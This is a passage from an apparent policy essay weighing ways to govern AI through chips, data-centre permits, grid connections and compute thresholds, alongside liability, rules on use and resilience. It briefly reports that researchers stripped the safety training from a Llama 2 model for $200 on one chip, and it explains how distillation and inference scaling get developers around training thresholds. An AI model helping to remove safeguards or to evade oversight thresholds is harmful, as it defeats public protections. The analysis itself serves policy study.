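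There is no proof that the money has changed any licensing decision. By May 2026, BIS had approved 879,868 H200s and similar AMD chips for companies with Chinese ties, out of more than 3.4 million requested, according to the Associated Press' *Treasury Secretary Says No Further Restrictions are Needed for Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026). An agency interested only in revenue would presumably have approved more. But when Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that older Nvidia chips needed no further restrictions, outsiders couldn't tell how much the revenue had influenced his position. A levy at the same rate on domestic and foreign sales would largely remove this doubt, since the government would gain little by favouring sales to China over domestic ones.

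The income is also unreliable. In November, Nvidia announced that it had stopped shipping these chips to China. The Business Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* reports that the company gave no reason. An agency that had hired inspectors with the money would now have to find another way to pay them.

### When a tax works better than a limit

The H200 policy combines the 25% charge with a quantity limit of half of domestic sales, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). The economist Martin Weitzman worked out when charges are better than quantity limits, and vice versa, in *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974).

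A regulator has to choose between a tax and a cap before knowing how much firms will value the activity. A tax tells the regulator what each extra unit will cost firms but not how many units they will use, while a cap sets the maximum quantity but leaves the regulator unsure how much firms will lose by staying within it. The tax works better if each extra unit does about the same harm as the last, and the cap works better if the harm from an extra unit rises steeply compared with the rate at which its value to firms falls.

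Suppose each unit of computing does $50 of harm. If demand is weak, the first unit is worth $80 to firms and each further unit is worth $1 less than the one before. If demand is strong, the first unit is worth $120 and the value falls at the same rate. The regulator considers both equally likely, and can impose either a tax of $50 per unit or a cap of 50 units.

| | Weak demand | Strong demand |
|---|---|---|
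| Units used with the tax | 30 | 70 |
| Units used with the cap | 50 | 50 |

With the tax, firms use all the units that are worth more than the harm they do, and only those. When demand is weak, the cap allows 20 units that are worth about $40 each but do $50 of harm each. When demand is strong, it blocks 20 units that are worth about $60 each and would also do $50 of harm each. The loss in either case is about 20 × $10 = $200.

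Now suppose that the first 60 units do no harm, but going above 60 causes a disaster that costs $1 million. A cap of 60 prevents it. With the $50 tax, strong demand leads to 70 units and the disaster happens. A $60 tax would hold strong demand to exactly 60 units. But if demand were weak, firms would use only 20, giving up 40 harmless units worth about $40 each, or $1,600 in total. And if demand were strong but the regulator had underestimated it by $1 per unit, firms would use 61 units and the disaster would still happen.

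Noise and strain on a power grid usually get worse gradually, at least until the grid nears its limit, so a tax suits them fairly well. The second example looks more like the danger that a hostile army gets enough chips for a particular weapon, or that a developer trains a model able to cause mass deaths. A 5% levy wouldn't deter such a buyer. But nobody knows where the threshold for disaster is, so a cap could also fail if it were set in the wrong place. The H200 limit is also not a fixed cap in Weitzman's sense, because it rises with American sales.

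### The Gujarat emissions market

A regulator can also set a cap and let firms trade under it. Gujarat's pollution regulator, which took part in the earlier experiments on inspections and auditors, began trying this in the industrial city of Surat in 2019. Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande, Nicholas Ryan and Anant Sudarshan report the results in *Can Pollution Markets Work in Developing Countries?* (2025).

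Researchers studied 317 plants, most of them coal-burning textile mills, and randomly assigned 162 to a market for particulate emissions permits. The other 155 stayed under the old rules, which limited the concentration of particulates in each plant's smoke and relied on the threat of closure or prosecution. In the market, the regulator capped the total weight of particulates from all 162 plants. It gave out most of the permits free and auctioned the rest, and plants could trade their permits.

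Each plant also paid a deposit in advance. If it held too few permits at the end of a trading period, the regulator could deduct a charge for every kilogram the permits didn't cover. Officials no longer had to choose between ignoring a violation and closing a factory, and they didn't need to win a court case to collect the charge.

Plants in the market cut their emissions by 20–30% compared with the others. They held permits for about 99% of what they emitted, even though auditors in the state had routinely falsified their reports. Greenstone and colleagues estimated from the plants' bids that the market lowered the cost of achieving a given level of emissions by 11–14%, because plants that could cut pollution cheaply made more of the cuts.

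The market depended on continuous meters in the chimneys, which sent readings to the regulator. Plants in both groups had meters, so the difference in emissions came from the market, not the meters alone. But without the meters, officials could not have known how many permits each plant needed. The researchers also helped design and run the scheme, and an agency without that help might manage it less well.

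Data centres already have electricity meters, usually read by a supplier that loses money if it records too little. A government could therefore run a similar market in data-centre power with equipment it can trust. A market in computing operations would have to wait for secure meters.

Trading permits would also be riskier for chips than for particulate pollution. A kilogram of particulates does roughly the same damage whichever factory in Surat emits it, so it matters little who buys the permit. The danger from 1,000 chips depends heavily on who uses them, and a smuggler or a foreign army might well outbid a hospital. A government that wanted a market in computing permits would therefore still need to check the buyers.

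## The case for using grid connections and building permits

City planners and electricity companies already decide whether a data centre opens and how much power it gets, without needing to understand AI. A large data centre is too big to hide, can't run without electricity, and needs several permissions before construction starts. Supporters of this approach want governments to use those permissions to slow construction and to bargain with the companies. Governments could also attach conditions to the permissions that cover what happens inside the building.

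Refusing permission takes very little regulatory capacity. BIS has to find a smuggled chip before it can act, whereas a county can block a data centre simply by not approving the application. The developer is then left with expensive land that produces no income.

### Permission to build

In the United States, the first permission to build a data centre usually comes from a city or county, whose zoning rules determine what an owner may build on a site. *Coming to a county near you* (Aton, 2026) reports that by August 2026, at least one city or county in most states had moved to pause new data centres. Most of these moratoria are meant to be temporary and give officials time to write standards. Companies find it harder to lobby hundreds of local governments than a few statehouses.

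Local powers vary widely. Seattle has stopped new data centres while it studies their effects, but Texas counties, unlike Texas cities, generally have no zoning authority, according to Mondaq. Hill County, the first in Texas to adopt a moratorium, dropped it two weeks later after a developer sued.

Environmental permits come next, often from a state agency. On 14 July 2026 Governor Kathy Hochul made New York the first state to halt them for large data centres. Executive Order 62 applies to sites that use, or could use, 50 megawatts or more. The state's environment department must stop processing applications for discretionary permits (those that officials may choose to refuse) for wetlands, air, water and similar matters if the applications were incomplete on that date. Sites used mainly for manufacturing, research, education or medical care are exempt. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Key Takeaways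 from New York Data Center Permitting Pause* (2026) notes that the order does not affect local permits, so a developer that needs no discretionary state permit may be able to keep building.

The order has no fixed deadline, according to Foley & Lardner's *New York Just Pressed Pause on Large Data Center Permitting* (2026), though Hochul has described the halt as lasting about a year. The halt ends when the state's Department of Public Service finishes a study of how data centres affect the grid, water, air and nearby communities. The department must also hold a technical conference on large grid connections by 31 December 2026 and publish proposals by 12 February 2027.

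The legislature had already passed a stricter bill, the New York State Senate's *Responsible Data Center Development Act* (2026), on 4 June. For one year, it would stop the environment department from issuing permits to new data centres of 20 megawatts or more. Developers would have to hold a public hearing at least three months before receiving a permit. Utilities would have to put large data centres in a separate rate class that pays the full cost of serving them.

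The bill would halt permits for a year but give the department 18 months to finish its environmental report, so the department might have to start issuing permits again before it knew the results. Hochul's order avoids this by lasting until the study is complete, although a slow study could keep developers waiting much longer than a year.

Hochul has until the end of 2026 to sign or veto the bill, which technology firms strongly oppose, according to WXXI News' *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings* (2026). The bill had not yet reached her on 2 December, Dalban (2026) reported in *New York Lawmakers Say the State’s Data Center Moratorium Doesn’t Go Far*. The law firm Hodgson Russ expects a veto, according to its *Governor Hochul Signs First Statewide Data Center Moratorium in the U.S*.

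A governor can impose a halt on data centres quickly, but can probably lift it just as quickly after a change of mind. In May, Governor Hochul told reporters that she wasn't considering a full moratorium, and within months she was campaigning on one, according to WAMC's *WNYC's Jon Campbell discusses how Gov. Hochul has positioned herself* (2026). Maine's legislature passed an 18-month freeze on large data centres, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it in April (Casper 2026, *New York Assembly Approves One Year Pause on Large Data Centers*).

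### The contract for power

A data centre with all its permits still needs a contract with an electricity company. The company may have to build lines and substations years in advance. If the data centre then uses less power than it reserved, regulators may let the company recover the cost from households.

Ohio's utility regulator approved a tariff in July 2025 to deter companies from reserving power for data centres that may never open. Large data centres must pay for at least 85% of the capacity they contract for, for up to 12 years, even if they use less (Faivre and Cen). A company that reserves 100 megawatts and uses 50 pays for 85.

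Texas faces the same problem on a larger scale. Demand on its main grid peaked at 86 gigawatts in 2024, and the grid operator, ERCOT, forecast 130 to 150 gigawatts of additional demand by 2030, according to the Texas Senate Research Center's *Bill Analysis* (2025). The forecast probably counts some projects more than once, because a developer can request power in several places and build in only one.

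Texas's 2025 law on large electricity users, *S.B. No. 6*, sets standards for new or expanded connections above 75 megawatts. The developer must pay at least $100,000 for an initial study, show that it controls the land and provide financial security. It must also disclose any similar request elsewhere in Texas that might lead it to change or withdraw this one. An electricity company can check all of this with its existing staff.

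The Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, which President Trump signed on 3 December 2026, extends part of this approach to the whole country. Utilities may not charge other customers for the extra cost of supplying a data centre, and an owner who leaves early owes whatever the utility has not recovered, according to Coin Insider's *U.S. Enacts Law Requiring New Transmission Pricing Rules for Crypto Miners*. Federal energy regulators have 90 days to revise their pricing policy for long-distance transmission.

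Before starting work on a new data centre connection, the utility must now ask for financial guarantees or a contribution. States can put data centres in a separate class with different connection terms (Libnanews, *Trump signe la réforme énergétique*). But the act also shortens some reviews of energy projects, and *Congress approves milestone legislation to super charge data center growth, renewable energy* (Blum, 2026) describes it as a major boost to the AI boom. The act gives electricity companies stronger contracts and opponents of new power projects less time to object.

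### Running conditions and the off switch

The Texas law also applies after a data centre opens. Some sites have backup generators that can supply at least half their demand. When the grid is running short and ERCOT has used nearly all the services it can buy, it can have the local utility order those sites to switch to their generators or use less power. In a separate voluntary programme, ERCOT pays large users to reduce demand during an emergency, with at least 24 hours' notice.

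If supply still falls short, the grid operator orders "firm load shed", which means cutting off customers to prevent a wider blackout. Large users that connect to high-voltage transmission lines after 31 December 2025 must be ready to be cut off, and the utility must ensure any necessary shut-off equipment is in place before it connects them. Critical industrial sites and gas facilities are exempt.

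Utility Dive says this duty applies to users of 75 megawatts or more, but the disconnection clause contains no such threshold. According to Butler Snow's *Texas Legislature Adopts New Law Regarding Large Load Interconnection and Operation*, the clause covers all non-critical users connected at transmission voltage. Travis Kavulla of the power company NRG told Utility Dive that the law could prevent a repeat of February 2021, when millions of households lost power in a winter storm while nearby industrial plants kept running.

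Another part of the Texas law would suit a weak regulator much less well. When a developer wants a new data centre to draw power directly from an existing power station, ERCOT has 120 days to study the plan, and the state's utility commission then has 60 days to decide. If the commission misses its deadline, the plan counts as approved. An understaffed regulator will miss deadlines, so it needs a rule like the one in New York's order, under which the developer has to wait if the department is slow.

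### Time to write rules, or investment lost

Supporters of New York's moratorium on data centres mainly want time to learn. Didi Barrett, a member of the state assembly, said New Yorkers wanted to understand the effects of large data centres and learn from other states, according to the governor's release in EIN Presswire's *First Statewide Moratorium on Data Centers*. In Virginia, one state they could learn from, the legislature's review commission estimated that demand for power would double within ten years if nothing constrained it, mostly because of data centres, and that costs would probably rise for all customers.

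Delay also gives the state bargaining power. New York is preparing a framework to guide local negotiations over infrastructure, childcare, wages and local hiring, and developers will want those negotiations to end quickly. Governor Hochul has also asked officials to consider a grid fund, possibly with an insurance pool that developers would pay into in case planned data centres never use the power they requested (EIN Presswire's *Governor Hochul Highlights First Statewide Moratorium on New Hyperscale Data Centers*). Public opinion helps the state, since only one in three Americans approves of the fast pace of construction, according to a poll in Reuters' *New York becomes the first state to impose a data center moratorium* (2026).

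Opponents expect developers to go elsewhere. Digital Realty, which operates data centres, told Reuters that the halt would probably push investment out of New York. Getlen (2026), in *New York’s Temporary Data Center Moratorium Could Mean Permanent Losses*, gives figures from Cleanview, a company that tracks large data centres:

| State | Sites operating | Capacity (MW) | Sites planned | Planned capacity (MW) |
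|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virginia | 371 | 17,378 | 438 | 36,406 |
| Texas | 129 | 7,036 | 241 | 98,633 |
| New York | 9 | 205 | 25 | 9,797 |

The Virginia commission estimated that the data centre industry contributes 74,000 jobs and $9.1 billion a year to the state's economy. Lawyers who advise developers told Getlen that projects take years to arrange and that uncertainty alone can end them.

The halt will probably cost New York much less than these potential gains from data centres. The planned capacity is 48 times what the state's large sites have now, and developers would surely have abandoned some of those plans even without the halt. In Virginia, most of the economic benefit comes from construction, which a one-year halt postpones unless the developer leaves for good. Some developers will leave, though, since Texas alone has plans for ten times as much capacity.

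The complaint that a halt is blunt seems fair. New York's order treats a site with its own clean power and recycled cooling water the same as one that would strain local power and water supplies. It also encourages developers to build just below the limit. Brent Gilfedder, a lawyer at King & Spalding, expects some to choose 49 megawatts, much as the state's apartment developers stop at 99 units to avoid a wage rule. Both problems are smaller under Ohio's tariff, because a developer that uses the power it reserves pays little extra and can start building at once.

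### What these powers can do for AI safety

Very little of this concerns AI safety. Campaign groups urged Hochul to sign the stricter bill in a letter published by Food & Water Watch (2026), citing electricity costs, pollution, water, land and noise. The environmental report the bill requires covers similar subjects, along with electronic waste and public subsidies.

New York handles AI safety through a different law, the RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. *Hochul Adds New Restrictions to Data Center Development in New York* (Hallum, 2026) describes new safety and incident reporting as applying to data-centre developers and operators. But the governor's office says its new digital safety office will first regulate large developers of frontier AI, meaning the most advanced models, under the act (EIN Presswire, *In the Finger Lakes Region, Governor Hochul Highlights First Statewide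 Moratorium*). A company that only owns the building would seem to have no such duties.

The clearest exception is a federal bill that Senator Bernie Sanders introduced in March 2026. It would halt construction of new data centres nationwide until Congress passes a law to protect the public from the dangers of AI. A halt in one state mostly moves the chips to another, which may satisfy local residents but doesn't make AI safer. A national halt would be harder to avoid, although companies could still build abroad and the chips already installed would keep running.

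The size limits give some idea of which AI projects these powers could reach. An H100 needs about 1.275 kilowatts with its share of the server, so a 50-megawatt site could run at most

50,000 ÷ 1.275 ≈ 39,200

of them. The table also shows how long that many chips would take to reach the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations, at 40% of their peak 16-bit speed.

| Limit | Power | H100s at most | Time to 10²⁵ operations |
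|---|---|---|---|
| US export limit on rentals to Chinese companies | about 1 MW | 757 | a little over a year |
| New York bill | 20 MW | 15,700 | 19 days |
| New York order | 50 MW | 39,200 | 7 days |
| Texas connection standards | 75 MW | 58,800 | 5 days |

Cooling would reduce the number of chips somewhat, but a developer could still train a model well above the EU threshold at a site too small for New York's order to cover. A company that rents a thousand smuggled chips is far below all three state limits. These powers are therefore most useful against the largest sites, such as one planned in Texas with a capacity of 7,650 megawatts.

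For those sites, early warning may be the most valuable thing a regulator gets. A developer has to identify itself and state how much power it wants long before the chips arrive. An AI safety office could use this information to list the largest sites and estimate how many chips each could run, without asking the AI companies for anything. Texas law would currently prevent this, because a utility may share details of a developer's competing requests only with the state commission and the grid operator. The legislature could amend the law to let utilities share them with the safety office too.

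The shut-off equipment in Texas would be a poor way to stop a dangerous AI system. The law provides for its use during a power shortage, so officials would need separate authority to use it for anything else. A site with enough backup generation could keep running without the grid, and cutting the power would not affect copies of the model on other machines. The equipment would work best against a long training run that needs the whole site, if somebody with the authority to act knew about the run in time.

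### Adding safety conditions to a permit

A state could go further and make safety a condition of building. For example, it could let a developer open a 60-megawatt data centre only if the owner accepted three requirements. An independent auditor would count the chips and test the locks every year. The operator would check the identity and ownership of any customer renting more than 757 H100s, and keep records of those checks. The operator would also report any theft of chips or model weights within a few days.

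A planning office could enforce most of this without specialists, because it would only need to check that the auditor's certificate had arrived. It would also have repeated chances to enforce the rules, because data centres often expand. The Texas standards apply to enlarged connections as well as new ones, so an operator that ignored its duties could have its next application refused.

The law limits what an agency can demand. An environmental department can restrict noise and pollution because the legislature gave it power over them, but a court would probably reject the same department's demand that data centres check their customers. Davis Wright Tremaine raises a similar question about whether Hochul's order creates new requirements without formal rulemaking. It is safest for the legislature to write the condition into law, as Texas did when it required large electricity users to disclose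 their backup generators.

The US Constitution also restricts what governments can demand in exchange for a permit. In *Nollan* (1987) and *Dolan* (1994), the Supreme Court held that a demand for land must be connected to the harm a project would cause and roughly proportional to it. The Court has since applied this test to demands for money, and in 2024 it confirmed that the test also applies to legislatures. A duty to keep records takes neither land nor money, so the test probably wouldn't block it. A compulsory payment into a national AI safety fund would be much riskier, because a county would struggle to show that one building caused the harm the fund is meant to address.

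The law limits how a permit could give the government access to customer records. In 2015 the Supreme Court struck down a Los Angeles rule that made hotels show their guest registers to the police on demand, because hotel owners had no chance to challenge a demand before facing punishment. A 1986 federal law generally stops companies that sell computing services to the public from giving customer records to the government without legal process or the customer's consent. A permit could still require the operator to keep the records and produce them in response to a subpoena. Totals, such as the number of chips on site, would be easier to collect because they don't identify customers.

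States can't run their own foreign policy. Massachusetts penalised companies that did business with Burma, but in 2000 the Supreme Court ruled that federal sanctions overrode the state's law. Courts might strike down a permit that banned Chinese customers for the same reason. A permit that required the operator to record who owned each customer would be more likely to survive. Congress could also remove some state powers over grid connections and building permits, as the FRONTIER Act would do with state audit duties.

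Conditions written now would mostly not apply to existing data centres. A developer that already has its permits, or has spent heavily in reliance on them, may also have a legal right to build under the old rules. The new conditions would therefore apply mainly to sites that open in several years' time.

A contract could avoid some of these problems because the company agrees to it. A Michigan bill would block local approval and the grid connection until the operator signs a binding agreement with the community on matters such as hiring, water use and investment. Such an agreement could in principle include a yearly security audit. But a town that can ask for only a few things will probably prefer cheaper water or a new school, because most of the benefit of safer AI goes to people who live elsewhere. A state that wants safety conditions would have to make them standard, so that towns don't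 have to give up anything else to get them.

It should also keep them short. A requirement to count the chips once a year would fit on one page. Illinois legislators have been negotiating a 638-page bill on data centres that would require reports on water and energy use. It failed in the spring and again in the autumn session, according to CBS News' *Data center inaction*. When reporters asked its sponsor in the state House, Robyn Gabel, what was left to settle, she said "everything". A senator has since proposed a 48-page alternative that concentrates on community agreements and leaves much of the water and energy regulation for later.

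## The case against regulating AI through computing power

Nearly every instrument so far depends on chips, data centres or electricity being a practical way to control AI. Some critics think computing power is a poor and worsening measure of danger. Others worry more about the governments and companies that would exercise control over AI, or think export controls mainly help China build its own chip industry.

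### How efficiency erodes a threshold

The EU AI Act sets a fixed threshold of 10²⁵ training operations. Sara Hooker, a computer scientist whom Ansari quotes, calls such thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk", because the link between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly.

Developers keep finding better methods and better data, so each year they need less compute to train a model of a given ability. Estimates of the yearly gain in efficiency vary widely. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of 10 times, with an 80% chance that it is between 2 and 50. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a 2024 study that found 2 to 6 times. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates 60 times when some levels of ability are given more weight than others, and 16 times when the median is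 used.

Suppose a developer needs 10²⁶ operations today to train a model with some dangerous ability. If efficiency improves by a factor of *g* each year, the developer will need

10²⁶ ÷ *g*ᵗ

operations after *t* years. The table shows when this falls to the EU's threshold. It also shows how long the training would take, two years from now, on 757 H100s running at 40% of their peak 16-bit speed. That is the most a foreign data centre can rent to Chinese companies without an American licence.

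| Yearly gain | Time until the model needs only 10²⁵ operations | Training time on 757 H100s in two years |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 3.3 years | 2.6 years |
| 3 times | 2.1 years | 14 months |
| 10 times | 1 year | 39 days |
| 50 times | 7 months | 1.5 days |

A regulator could keep lowering the threshold, but it would then have to supervise many more models. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts that 165 models will exceed 10²⁵ operations by the end of 2028, and 81 will exceed 10²⁶. Ansari mentions a proposal to raise the EU's threshold to 10²⁶. Based on that forecast, the change would roughly halve the number of models to supervise, but it would immediately exempt the model in the example.

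### Ways around the training count

Developers can also make a finished model more capable by letting it work longer on each task. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, gives a rule of thumb in which ten times more computing during use helps about as much as five times more during training. A model trained with 10²⁴ operations and given 10,000 times the usual computing on a task would then perform like one trained with

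10²⁴ × 10,000^0.7 ≈ 6 × 10²⁶

operations, although its training was far below the EU's threshold. Ord adds that many of these methods stop helping at some point, however much computing the user pays for. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, finds that none of the thresholds in the EU's law, the revoked American order and Britain's voluntary regime covers computing during use. A law could count it, but officials would then be regulating what people do with a model, which is harder to observe than how somebody trained it.

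In distillation, a small model learns from the outputs of a large one, called its teacher. In an early case that Epoch AI describes, the small model kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of the training compute. The teacher may still exceed the threshold, so distillation gets a developer round the law most easily when somebody else owns the teacher. Specialised models can also be powerful with little training compute. Sastry and colleagues give the example of AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins better than people can and took fewer than 10²³ operations to train. The 2023 American order set a separate threshold at that level for models trained on biological sequences.

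A developer might also hide a training run by spreading it over many sites. Milton Mueller, a scholar of internet governance, argues that AI compute is "just distributed computing", and that governments could control it only by controlling distributed computing in general. But Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) found that the largest models trained over the internet had used about a thousandth of the compute of the leading models. The compute used by these decentralized projects was growing 20-fold a year, against 5-fold for the leading models, so they would need about five and a half years to catch up even if both trends continued. Epoch AI doubts that the projects can gather enough chips to do so this decade.

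### Why defenders still want thresholds

Sastry and colleagues reply that better methods help the leading companies too. As long as more compute keeps producing better models, the most capable models will come from a few companies that regulators can watch. This is a good answer for new dangers, but not for a capability that was already dangerous two years ago and is now cheap to build.

Defenders can also point to *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), which suggests that large developers get most of the benefit from better methods. It compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older kind of network. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at 10¹⁵ operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. If that pattern holds, somebody with a small cluster gains much less than a large developer from the same discovery, and thresholds erode more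 slowly than the headline estimates suggest. But the experiments stopped at 10¹⁸ operations, so any conclusion about models near the EU's threshold requires extrapolating far beyond the data.

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) defends the threshold as "one tool among many". A regulator would use it to select models for closer examination, including tests of what they can do. Those tests have a similar weakness, because *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) found that one score at one computing budget can't fully describe a leading model. A tester has to try several budgets and judge whether a poor result reflects the model or the test. Counting operations takes much less skill, so a weak regulator is likely to depend on the threshold more than its defenders recommend.

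Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, accepts most of the technical objection and concludes that governments should act sooner. A leading model may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run, so stopping the training is far easier than controlling the finished model. Barnett describes a system in which governments would move all large groups of AI chips into monitored data centres and lower the threshold as efficiency improved.

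The central question is how long a developer below the threshold takes to match a dangerous capability first reached above it. Existing data don't quite measure this lag. Epoch AI finds that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. It also finds that a single gaming chip costing under $2,500 can run models as good as the best of 6 to 12 months earlier. Both figures measure access to a capability, but developers may have trained those models on large clusters. A better record would list the smallest training run that had produced each dangerous capability, counting any teacher model and the computing used on each task. A training threshold would give regulators time to prepare if the lag were several years, but would be nearly useless if the lag were a few months.

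### Who would hold the power

The political objection would apply even if compute measured danger perfectly. AI as Normal Technology's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* compares AI with nuclear weapons, whose spread governments could limit partly because enriched uranium is hard to do without. It argues that AI has no such physical bottleneck, since the main techniques are well known and rivals, especially states, can match the leaders within months.

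The newsletter calls chip export controls a modest intervention, but predicts that a government serious about keeping dangerous capabilities out of reach would need more and more power. After chips, the government would have to restrict downloadable models and then access to models over the internet. The newsletter therefore calls for supporters to specify in advance where they would stop. Barnett's plan illustrates the concern. To keep a threshold effective for more than a few months, governments would probably have to restrict some AI research, and one way to enforce that is to track researchers and interview them regularly about their work.

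Control over compute is already concentrated. Google alone owns about a quarter of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer*. Sastry and colleagues, who favour governing compute, warn that central control of it could entrench inequality and help rulers suppress dissent.

Monitoring how people use models affects every user, while rules on training affect only a small number of developers. Ansari expects monitoring to raise more serious privacy problems than training rules do, and finds that the law on it lags behind the technology. This is a difficulty for critics who want to replace training thresholds with checks on use, because those checks could require more surveillance.

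The danger of abuse is greatest where courts can't restrain officials. A ministry that can find out who rents AI chips and order a cloud company to cut them off could use those powers against an opposition newspaper. Independent judges might restore the newspaper's service within days. Without them, the newspaper would have nobody to appeal to, and the cloud company might obey to protect its own permits.

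Defenders mainly answer that regulators should leave small users alone. Sastry and colleagues estimate that AI data-centre chips made up less than 1% of high-end chips produced in 2022, and fewer than one in 400,000 chips overall. They put the price of 10²⁶ operations at $100 million or more in 2024, which no university laboratory could pay. They also hope for hardware that would reveal only whether a computation had complied with the rules.

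This protection conflicts with Barnett's answer to the technical objection. If efficiency improves tenfold a year, a model that costs $100 million to train can be matched for $1 million two years later. A government would then have to either keep the threshold and miss the new model, or lower it and start supervising start-ups and universities. If efficiency only doubled each year, matching the model would still cost $25 million after two years, and the conflict would take much longer to matter.

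Governments could test the critics' prediction by publishing how many customers' records officials demand each year, why they demand them, and how often courts refuse. If the demands spread to smaller customers and to purposes unrelated to the original danger, the critics are right. If a government won't publish these figures, people have good reason not to trust it with the power to demand records.

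### Whether controls build a rival industry

Hugging Face, which hosts open AI models, presents the strategic objection in *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* (2025). It observes that American export controls have coincided with faster Chinese chip production, and thinks scarcity probably drove Chinese developers to find more efficient methods, which they then released publicly. If so, the controls have also helped make compute thresholds less effective. Sastry and colleagues add that a separate Chinese supply chain would leave other governments less able to govern AI through chips.

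Chinese production has grown. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* estimates that Huawei shipped 507,000 Ascend AI chips in 2024 and 805,000 in 2025. Chinese companies together delivered 1.65 million AI chips as Nvidia's share of the Chinese market fell below 60%, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia market share in China falls to less than 60 percent*. Huawei expected $12 billion in revenue from AI chips in 2026.

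Huawei's newer 950PR performs between the H100 and the H200 and 2.8 times as well as the H20, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year*. Those comparisons can't both refer to total processing performance (TPP), because 2.8 times the H20's TPP is less than half the H100's.

Defenders reply that China remains far behind in quantity. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei in 2026 and will have 11 times as much in 2028, while its advantage in computing power per gigabyte of memory grows from nearly 3 times to 9 times. Multiplying the two gives Nvidia a lead in total computing power of roughly 200 times in 2026 and 100 times in 2028. The revenue gap is much smaller. Huawei's $12 billion is about an eighteenth of Nvidia's revenue in fiscal 2026, and Huawei may be able to charge more for each unit of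 computing because its main competitor is largely shut out.

China's largest sites are smaller too. Epoch AI estimated in November that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest. China still relies on foreign chips. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that smugglers had brought in the computing power of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s by the end of 2025.

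The timing doesn't prove that the controls caused the growth. The Chinese government has pushed data centres to buy domestic chips, so Huawei would probably have expanded anyway. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* argues that loosening the controls would help China more. It calculates that three million H200s exported in 2026 would provide more computing power than China could produce itself until 2028 or 2029.

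The controls slow China down as long as

computing power kept out > extra Chinese output that the controls cause.

Analysts can roughly estimate the left side from the licences that companies request. The right side depends on how much Huawei would have produced without the controls, which nobody can observe. The most useful substitute is China's yearly output of high-bandwidth memory, because memory currently limits Huawei most. If that output grows much faster than Epoch AI forecasts, the strategic objection will become hard to answer.

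### Liability after harm

Some critics would let people sue for the damage AI causes instead of controlling chips in advance. Developers wouldn't need official approval, but they would take care because they expected to pay for accidents. The economist Steven Shavell argued in 1984 that liability works better than regulation when firms know more about the risks than the regulator does, as they do when the regulator has no technical staff. He thought liability worked worse when firms couldn't pay for the full harm or when victims were unlikely to sue.

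Suppose a developer worth $10 billion runs a 1-in-1,000 risk each year of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected harm is $1 billion a year. The developer can lose only what it owns, so its expected loss is

$10 billion ÷ 1,000 = $10 million

a year, and it has no financial reason to spend more than that on prevention. Sastry and colleagues would therefore keep advance controls for harms too large for anyone to compensate, and leave smaller ones to penalties afterwards.

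Liability requires few inspectors, but it depends heavily on capable courts. A victim has to identify the system that caused the damage and persuade a judge who may know nothing about AI, while the developer can easily spend more on experts. A weak court that takes eight years to decide a case protects the public no better than a weak regulator. The developer may also be abroad and have no local assets for the court to seize.

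### Rules on uses

A government could regulate what people do with AI, regardless of how much compute went into it. The banking regulator would supervise AI in lending, for example, and the medicines agency would supervise it in hospitals. These bodies already know their industries and can withdraw a bank's or a hospital's licence. But each needs somebody who understands AI, so a country with ten specialists would have to divide them among many offices. Together, these bodies would also have to make far more judgements than a regulator supervising a few chipmakers.

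The technology for checking how AI is used at large AI companies is fairly mature. Ansari rated 20 ways to monitor, verify or restrict use, and found that 15 rest on technology that major providers already sell or run. None was adequate against a state that ran the models itself. Users who can modify a model can also remove its built-in controls. Sastry and colleagues report that researchers removed the safety training from a version of Meta's Llama 2 for $200, using one chip. Rules on use therefore suit banks and hospitals, which can lose their licences, much better than criminals with downloaded models.

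### Resilience

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect highly capable models to remain widely available whatever governments do. They call resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks and say it "must become central". RAND (2026) defines resilience as the ability to withstand shocks, adapt and recover. That could mean fixing software flaws faster, screening orders for synthetic DNA, or making sure a hospital can work without its computers for a week.

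Resilience measures help even when only partly carried out, unlike chip controls, which a smuggler can evade through one unguarded route. If half the hospitals in a country have working backups, the patients in those hospitals are safer. AI companies also have little reason to resist such measures, although water and power companies may object to the cost.

Resilience still requires a capable state. *AI as Normal Technology* blames American neglect of resilience partly on a slow and rigid federal government, and says this makes it tempting to restrict a few AI companies instead. Kapoor and colleagues want to seriously reform institutions, but a country with weak institutions can't wait for that to protect its power grid. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) find in *Load-Bearing* that even in the United States, operators of critical infrastructure are adopting AI faster than anyone can guard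 against the risks.

Supporters of compute controls say they gain time to secure ordinary computer systems. *AI as Normal Technology* argues that they can gain a few months at most. In October, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put open-weight models six to seven months behind closed ones in cyber capabilities. The value of such a delay depends on how quickly the people defending these systems use it. Governments could measure this by timing how long utilities and hospitals take to fix a flaw after a warning. Six months' notice would halve the exposure of a water company that needs a year to fix a flaw, but would only postpone the attack on one that never fixes it.

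## Which instruments work in countries with weak institutions

Rich countries designed most of the policy instruments described so far and have most of the AI chips. But many of the chips that worry American officials pass through or run in countries with few inspectors and little influence over Nvidia or Washington. Some instruments still work in those countries, mainly the ones that give local officials little discretion and few opportunities to take bribes.

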